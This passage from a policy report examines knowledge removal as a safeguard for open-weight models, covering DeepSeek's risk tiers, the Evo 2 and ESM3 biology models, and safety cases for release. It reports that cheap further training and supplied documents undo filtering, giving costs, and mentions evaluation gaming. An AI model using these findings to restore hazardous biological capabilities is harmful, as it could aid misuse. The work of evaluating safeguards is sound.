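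Much therefore depends on how DeepSeek tests its models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas without the filters that protect the hosted service. That is a sensible minimum, but neither 刘 nor ChinaTechNews mentions further training in these tests. In the earlier hypothetical example, testing without outside filters would produce the filtered model's first score of 35, but the scores of 50 and 70 would appear only after further training.

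### How a filter could change a model's tier

DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a biology filter could lower a model's biology rating without changing its cyber security rating. Suppose a new model matches the leading closed models in both areas, which puts it in L3 for both. DeepSeek then filters the biology data used to train the next version, and that version's biological ability falls below that of the strongest open-weight model. The new version is in L1 for biology and needs no special justification there. It remains in L3 for cyber security, so DeepSeek still could not publish it without showing a safety margin in that area.

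Filtering would therefore be decisive only for a model whose main risks were biological or chemical. Such cases may be uncommon among the most capable general models, since strong programming ability tends to raise concerns about cyberattacks, which knowledge removal is poorly suited to address.

A competitor's release can also lower a model's rating, as under Microsoft's framework. DeepSeek's unfiltered model could drop from L2 to L1 if another company released one with more biological ability. But DeepSeek plans to record both the risk each release adds and its contribution to the cumulative total, which could limit this effect if the committee gives weight to the cumulative figure.

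Outsiders will have difficulty checking DeepSeek's safety assessments, because the company relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and, as ChinaTechNews notes, has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from inside the company, including its product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need.

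DeepSeek's future model cards may be more informative, because the company has promised that each will describe the pretraining data, summarise the test results and explain the release decision. If DeepSeek ever releases a model because it has removed dangerous knowledge, the model card should include that reason. The tiers apply to models that DeepSeek has developed but not yet released, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, so they do not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

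### Political pressure over Chinese models

American politicians have been debating Chinese open-weight models mainly as a national security question. In July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using these models, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic's chief executive also responded with *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), which denied that Anthropic had ever sought such a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

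His condition is close to the aim of knowledge removal, since a model that has really lost its dangerous abilities would meet it. But Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not those governments publish the weights.

In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. The Record reported that they wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

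Restrictions of this kind depend on where a model comes from. A Chinese developer that filtered its training data would be excluded just like one that did not, so filtering would gain it nothing in the American market. The restrictions would also do little to prevent biological misuse, because someone planning an attack could still download the weights. A purchasing rule based on what a model could do after further training would give developers in both countries a reason to filter, but officials would first need a test they trusted.

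## How is data exclusion treated for AI models built for biology?

Leaving out hazardous data is the main safeguard for openly released biology models, and often the only one. Before publishing the weights of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two prominent models trained on genetic and protein sequences, the developers removed data on many viruses. The models became much worse at tasks involving those viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. But later studies found that further training could restore some or nearly all of the missing ability, at low cost.

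No government or funder appears to require this kind of exclusion. Most of the recent proposals would instead control who can obtain the most sensitive new data.

### How biology models differ from chatbots

These models learn from strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins, or from the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. Scientists use them to predict the effects of a mutation or to design proteins not found in nature.

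In *Response to NIST Request for Information*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) explain on behalf of members of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of protein designers, that refusal training does not suit AI models built for biology. A chatbot may detect bad intent in the wording of a request, but a string of amino acids does not reveal why the user typed it. A model that withheld some protein structures would also fail at its basic scientific task.

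Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights is often impractical too. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, written for the research consortium EBRC, Rivera (2025) notes that many of these tools are built by academics, who usually can't afford to run servers for other people. They also value open science, and other researchers often need the weights to adapt a model to their own experiments. This leaves the training data as one of the few places where a developer can add safeguards.

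Company frameworks and AI laws rarely cover biology models. Most university groups have no frontier safety framework, and these models need relatively little computing power. Training the largest version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a special reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Rivera notes that AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, exceeded it. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins and may therefore be more open to misuse, used less than a six-hundredth of AlphaFold 3's computing power.

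### What the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

The Arc Institute, a research organisation, developed Evo 2 with partners including Stanford University and Nvidia. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training the model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, to keep an openly shared model from spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

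In tests by Brixi and colleagues, Evo 2 was bad at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses, and its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in laboratory measurements. When testers tried to get it to produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. The team warned that further training might get round the exclusion, but published the weights, code and training data.

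Because the data is public, anyone can look for viruses that the team missed, which makes this filter far easier to check than OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss. The 2026 commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge the abilities of models built on proprietary or state-controlled datasets.

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. For the open version, the company removed from the training data sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also removed some keywords linked to viruses and toxins, so that users could not request such proteins by function. EvolutionaryScale presents these steps on the model's download page as part of its approach to safety. According to Rivera, the filtering did not reduce general performance much, but the open model was significantly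 worse than an unfiltered one at predicting how mutations affect viruses.

Filtering biological sequences is easier than filtering text in one way, because databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. A developer can therefore remove a whole group of viruses without training a classifier to recognise dangerous passages, but deciding which groups to remove is difficult.

Other developers have kept the viral data. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a model specifically for studying viruses, so excluding viral data would have defeated its purpose. Curtis and colleagues report that, before releasing the weights, the team calculated the share of viruses in its training data that infect humans and other mammals, and asked independent experts to consider the consequences.

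### How well the exclusion holds up

The first tests of Evo 2 found that further training partly restored capabilities that data exclusion had removed. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version further on viruses that infect humans, then asked it to identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape the immune system. The model had never seen that virus. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 for a specialised tool.

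That is weak evidence of danger, since anyone interested in this task would do better with the specialised tool. Black and colleagues tested only prediction, not the design of new sequences, and had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could read, which may have reduced its performance. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

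*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger recovery on another test, which compares a model's predictions about mutations with laboratory results. The average correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The paper also reports signs that Evo 2 held some relevant information before any further training. The exclusion held up poorly among closely related viruses and better among more distant ones.

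The clearest evidence comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, because it compares the same models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The models used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the unfiltered versions improved by 0.20 at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the filtered versions improved by 0.07. On other proteins, both improved by 0.23.

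Filtering therefore removed the intended ability very precisely, but further training restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The team trained only one model of each kind, and its tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

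Scarce training data is probably the main barrier with language models, but it offers little protection with biology models because most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases.

### What exclusion costs medicine and virus research

The drawbacks of data exclusion fall almost entirely on scientists who work on viruses. Vaccine designers often need to stabilise a viral protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it, and gene therapists modify viruses to carry genes into particular cells. The Oxford researcher Oliver Crook told The New York Times (2026), "A lot of our science rests on viruses as technology." Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a model's skill with viruses could hold back vaccine design, which is most urgent during an epidemic.

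Curtis and colleagues cite a COVID-19 vaccine built from computer-designed proteins. South Korea and the United Kingdom approved it, and it did better than AstraZeneca's vaccine in clinical tests. It did not depend on Evo 2 or ESM3, but it shows the kind of benefit that could be lost if the best open tools are poor at virology.

Choosing carefully which data to exclude can preserve some of this work. Evo 2's developers kept bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, in the training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how researchers have since used Evo 2 and other models to design bacteriophages that attack *E. coli*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that are becoming more resistant to antibiotics.

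A narrower filter may also be a reasonable compromise. In the ESM-2 experiments, the narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries but had only about 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins overall. But the narrow filter removes the data that matter most to human medicine, so this compromise helps plant and animal virologists more than vaccine designers.

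The low cost of restoring excluded knowledge weakens the arguments both for and against exclusion. If a hostile group can restore the knowledge for $80, exclusion gives little protection against that group, but a vaccine laboratory can restore it just as cheaply and loses little. Exclusion then mainly hinders people who lack the skill to train a model. That protection is worth having when it does no harm to other fields, but it is a weak reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

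### What researchers told the US government

In October 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for advice on these models in NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). The request covered tools ranging from protein design software to automated laboratories. FedScoop reported that it stressed the dual-use problem. The Center for AI Policy's reply, *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), also stressed this problem.

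The protein designers were more worried about restrictions. Curtis and colleagues surveyed their community and found that opinions varied widely on whether safety or security concerns ever justify limiting access to a tool. Most respondents did not believe the reasons developers had given for limiting access, and some suspected that companies use biosecurity as an excuse to protect commercial interests. Google DeepMind, for example, published AlphaFold 3 without its code or weights. After scientists protested, it promised to release the weights within six months.

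The group did not oppose all safeguards, but it wanted evidence that a measure works before governments recommend it. It also asked officials to consider marginal risk and called for tests based on what a realistic attacker could do, including how hard it is to turn a computer design into a working weapon. No respondent to its survey described assessing a model itself for risk, although many probably use such models rather than build them.

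Rivera also objects that biology has far less training data than language does, so removing some of it can weaken a model more generally. He accepts filtering where it is appropriate but says developers should not treat it as a "primary means" of reducing risk, especially when they publish the weights.

The later experiments answer part of this. Excluding viruses from the training data did not noticeably harm the ESM-2 models' performance on other proteins, and slightly improved it in some cases. But the protection did not last, which supports his second point.

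### Grading data by risk

If anyone can restore a model's missing knowledge from public data, a government might do better to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from each kind of data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
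|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening beforehand |

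At the top two levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computing system and could take out only results that had been checked. The proposal would also bar them from taking out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, a stricter rule on open weights than any in the four company frameworks compared earlier.

Restricting access to some biological data has substantial support. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed governing some of this data much as hospitals handle sensitive health records. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) also proposes managed access to biological data, and NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply risk-based access tiers to the tools themselves.

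Data controls could make open-weight releases safer. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that governments would have less reason to worry about an open model if nobody could easily get the data needed to retrain it. The ESM-2 experiments give this some support, because the models became good at handling a particular family of viruses only with data from that family. The Evo 2 results suggest that a control covering one virus but not its close relatives would achieve much less.

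However, the proposal applies only to newly created data, and most of the sequences that Evo 2's developers left out are already public. It could keep future models from learning from richer experimental data, but it would do little to protect the exclusions in today's models. The five levels also assume that experimental measurements matter more than sequences alone, although the proposal acknowledges that some models predict viral fitness from sequences.

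### Would data controls slow the response to an outbreak?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the five levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic, when laboratories everywhere needed data on a new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This exception would work well once officials have recognised the outbreak, but it would help less in the first weeks, when they may still be arguing about how serious it is. It would therefore need to take effect almost automatically.

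Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have little chance to appeal. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines, an independent appeals process, and public money for secure computing that small laboratories could use. Without that money, Rivera's concern about fairness would be hard to answer, because rich laboratories could produce their own data while others waited for permission.

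### Is exclusion ever a condition of funding or release?

Developers of biological AI models currently decide for themselves what data to exclude. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to set binding rules, with NIH writing a first version if Congress is slow. These rules would govern access to data but would not directly require developers to exclude any. The 2023 executive order, since rescinded, only required developers of large biological models to submit reports.

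Funders have usually pushed researchers to share data rather than withhold it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) traces NIH's data-sharing policy to 2003, and researchers who publish a model face similar pressure from colleagues to share everything needed to reproduce it.

A funder could still act quickly. Rivera recommends that the White House science office define a narrow class of computer-based pathogen research that would need review before funding and again before release. Reviewers could ask a university team to justify its choice of training data while the team could still change it. But grant conditions would not bind a private company such as EvolutionaryScale, so Bloomfield and colleagues want their rules to apply to every scientist, regardless of funding source.

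## What evidence would justify relying on knowledge removal for a release?

A developer would need evidence that its model stays below the biological threshold after other people have trained it further and given it documents. It would also need to show that its tests reflect how much the model would help a real attacker, and to allow for methods that nobody has tried yet. None of the releases described above came with such a case. It is currently hardest to show that a model stays below the threshold when given documents, because filtered models can use hazardous text that a user supplies.

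### Arguing that the model cannot help

Developers usually argue that their safeguards prevent users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for a hypothetical hosted assistant. The assistant could help with an attack, but refusals, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and quick repairs make that help too difficult to obtain.

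Most of those protections disappear when a developer publishes the weights. A developer relying on knowledge removal has to make an inability case, an argument that the model cannot give the help however someone uses it. O'Brien and colleagues see their work as progress towards such cases for hosted models. For open-weight models, they describe filtering and circuit breaking as useful but breakable.

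If the model would cross the threshold without filtering, the developer has to support five claims:

1. Absence: the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.
2. Durability: it still lacks the knowledge after a stated amount of further training.
3. Outside information: documents and search tools do not make up for what is missing.
4. Relevance: the tests track real uplift.
5. Margin: the results leave enough room for better methods after release.

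The numbers in this example are invented and separate from those in the earlier one. A developer uses a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and sets its threshold at 60 per cent.

| Version tested | Score | Position against the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 70% | 10 points above |
| Filtered model | 35% | 25 points below |
| Filtered model after further training | 50% | 10 points below |
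| Filtered model with reference documents | 62% | 2 points above |

The claim about outside information fails, and that alone defeats the case, because anyone who downloads the model can use whichever method works best.

### Is the knowledge really absent?

Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on this test. The unfiltered model beat that by 45 points and the filtered model by 10, so the filter removed a little over three-quarters of the knowledge the test could detect. The filtered model's 10 points might reflect real knowledge or clever guessing from the answer options. The developer could find out by hiding the options, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

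The developer should test the version it intends to publish, with any refusals switched off. It should also check whether the model's score rises after training on text unrelated to biology, which would suggest that the model still had the knowledge. Unlearned models have often failed this kind of check, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed it.

The claim of absence has better published support than the other four, but the evidence comes from models much smaller than those likely to cross a threshold.

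### How much further training should the model withstand?

The score of 50 per cent means little until the developer explains how much training produced it, and with what text.

Computing power is a poor basis for the training budget because it costs so little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the cost of one full training attack in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000, which could pay for several hundred such runs. At the other extreme, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

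The $50 estimate applies only to an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting such text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. A budget should therefore specify the quality and amount of text before computing time, because a developer that used poor text would learn little about its filter, even from a long training run.

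Comparing safeguards with each other can hide how little it costs to overcome them. At roughly the same price per token as the $50 run, overcoming the suppression method in *DETER* would cost less than a dollar.

The developer should also report how the score changed during training. A score that levelled off at 50 per cent would be fairly reassuring, but if it was still climbing, the final figure would depend mostly on when the testers stopped. Under METR's draft example framework of August 2025, evaluators run AI agents until their performance starts to level off or they cost as much as a skilled human. A similar rule would suit further training.

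A developer can't use results from small models to set the computing budget for testing a large one. In the protein models, the computing needed to restore general performance on viral proteins rose from less than half an exaFLOP (10^18 operations) at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 exaFLOP at 3 billion. Results for language models conflict, so the developer would have to run the test on the model it plans to release.

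### Who should set the training budget?

The developer knows its model best, but it has a reason to choose a small attack budget for testing, because that makes the filter look stronger. The EU code still lets the developer decide which attackers are realistic. A regulator or safety institute could instead set a minimum budget before testing begins, and raise it as computing gets cheaper and better text becomes public.

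With a public minimum test, developers might design safeguards to survive that test and little else. But Casper and colleagues argue that the lack of common tests already creates an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards, so a public minimum would probably be an improvement. Outside testers should be free to go beyond it and choose their own methods, since a safeguard that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another.

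Testers also need a common unit for measuring attacks. Researchers currently use tokens, training steps, computing power or human effort, which makes results hard to compare. Few developers of leading open-weight models report any test of this kind. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile further training before release.

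The testers' skill matters as much as their budget. In the hosted example, Clymer and colleagues require red-team members who are more competent on average than the novices they represent, have comparable resources, and have strong incentives to succeed. An open-weight release needs a team as skilled as anyone likely to share a modified copy.

### When documents fill the gap

A result of 62 per cent can't support the developer's claim that the model is safe, even though it is barely over the threshold of 60. With 200 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 69 per cent. The true figure could be below 60, but it could also be as high as 69, and the burden of showing that the model is safe falls on the developer.

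A test that gives the model relevant documents would be more useful if it measured how much of the score comes from the documents alone. O'Brien and colleagues had their questions written so that non-experts could easily answer them after reading the relevant abstract. A model's success on these questions therefore does not show that it adds anything to what the abstract provides.

The developer should therefore give the same documents to novices without the model. If they scored 58 per cent, the model would be adding little, but if they scored 35 per cent, it would be helping novices use material they could not use by themselves.

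This comparison also needs harder tasks than finding a stated fact, such as deciding which of two conflicting papers to trust.

The developer trained one copy of the model further and gave documents to another, but it has not tested doing both to the same copy, as an attacker could. That test is important because none of the safeguards in *Deep Ignorance* withstood the combination, so the score would probably be higher than 62 per cent.

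### From a test score to real uplift

A threshold of 60 per cent would normally come from experience with unfiltered models. Filtering removes facts more readily than practical skill, so a filtered model that scores 50 per cent could be more useful to an attacker than an unfiltered model with the same score.

METR warns in its draft that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into a capacity for real-world harm, and uses them only as a starting point. The draft places a model in the dangerous tier if its biology scores are similar to those of three 2025 models whose developers had taken precautions, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, indicates otherwise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also prioritizes uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

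Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate harm using tests of safeguards. Experts judge how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, and how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates the expected harm with and without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds. Safeguards on a hosted model increase the time an attacker needs. For a filtered open-weight model, the developer could instead use the time and money needed to restore the knowledge.

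Suppose 100 novices each make a serious attempt at an attack. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without the model, 1 per cent with the unfiltered model and 0.3 per cent with the filtered one. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.1, 1 and 0.3 respectively, so filtering reduces the expected number added by the model from 0.9 to 0.2.

Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone publishes a fully restored copy, which every novice then uses. The expected number of added attacks rises from 0.2 to (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.34, an increase of 70 per cent.

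These inputs are invented, and real ones would rely heavily on expert guesswork. But unlike a test score, the calculation would at least show what the developer believed about shared copies.

### Why an irreversible release needs a larger margin

In the hosted example, the developer keeps looking for weaknesses after deployment and can correct them within a month, so its estimates only have to hold for about a month ahead. The estimates for an open-weight model have to hold for as long as people use it, which could be years.

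The same difficulty arises with the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out a five-step process for judging protections against misuse. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer of an open-weight model can follow all five steps, but if a later reassessment finds the safeguards inadequate, it can only warn people and improve the safeguards in its next model.

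The developer in the example might accept a margin of 5 points for a hosted model but require 15 for an open release. After further training, the filtered model is only 10 points below the threshold, so it would not meet the margin for an open release even if the developer solved the problem with documents.

Nobody has established how large the margin should be. O'Brien and colleagues note that adversarial tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case. METR's draft adopts the EU code's reasons for having one, and increases the margin if the developer can't find qualified outside evaluators.

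Developers could base the margin on retests of open-weight models from a year or two ago, using current methods and tools. If the models' scores had typically risen by 15 points since release, a 5-point margin would be hard to justify. Future increases might still be larger, especially if someone publishes a much better collection of biological text.

### What the developer could do next

A stricter filter might lower the score after further training, but it would remove more useful biology and require another training run. It would probably do less to stop the model from using documents it is given, because a model's ability to read and summarise comes mostly from other data.

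Circuit breaking could lower the 62 per cent score, but the developer could not rely on that reduction in an open release because further training undoes it.

Teaching the model false information is not a proven alternative. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately incorrect documents about biological threats to the training data and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by making them familiar enough with biology to guess better.

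If novices did nearly as well with the documents alone, the developer could revise its case to argue that the model adds little to the documents. The developer would still have to test the combination of documents and further training, and to meet the larger margin.

Otherwise, the sensible choice is to host the model. The developer could then control its search tool, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to databases of dual-use knowledge. For open release, the developer could train a less capable model that would stay well below the threshold even without filtering. The filter would then be an extra precaution rather than the main justification for release.

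### What evaluators and experts propose

In METR's August 2025 draft, the developer filters hazardous chemical and biological data to help keep a model out of the dangerous tier, and does not publish the model's weights if it reaches that tier anyway. Filtering can therefore make a release possible only by keeping the model below that tier. METR notes that the mitigations in the draft may not be sufficient for their tiers.

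The UK AI Security Institute considers training-data curation and audits with full access to the model the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. Such audits let outsiders measure what the model could do after modification. The institute calls worst-case testing with hostile further training "a crucial step" for open-weight releases, but says that no current technique offers a hard guarantee of safety.

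*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats much of this as unfinished research. Its priorities include shared filters for weapons-related text, more durable unlearning for open models, and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train the removed knowledge back into a model.

An earlier survey found less enthusiasm for knowledge removal. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures, including data curation and unlearning. They recommended eight of the measures as priorities, including outside audits, risk assessments before deployment, and filters on inputs and outputs, but not data curation or unlearning.

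Several experts thought filtering out specialised data could reduce chemical and biological risks, but some warned that a model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from safe material. The experts were more sceptical about unlearning. Eight per cent said it was not yet technically feasible, the second-highest share for any measure, and some doubted it would work for open models because users could recover the removed knowledge.

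The survey is weak evidence about whether to publish a particular model. Uuk and colleagues asked about large general-purpose models in general, and only about 12 of the 76 respondents specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The experts also answered a year before *Deep Ignorance* provided the best evidence for filtering. One of them thought careful data curation might work better for models built in the following two years, a period that ended in August 2026, than for more advanced ones.
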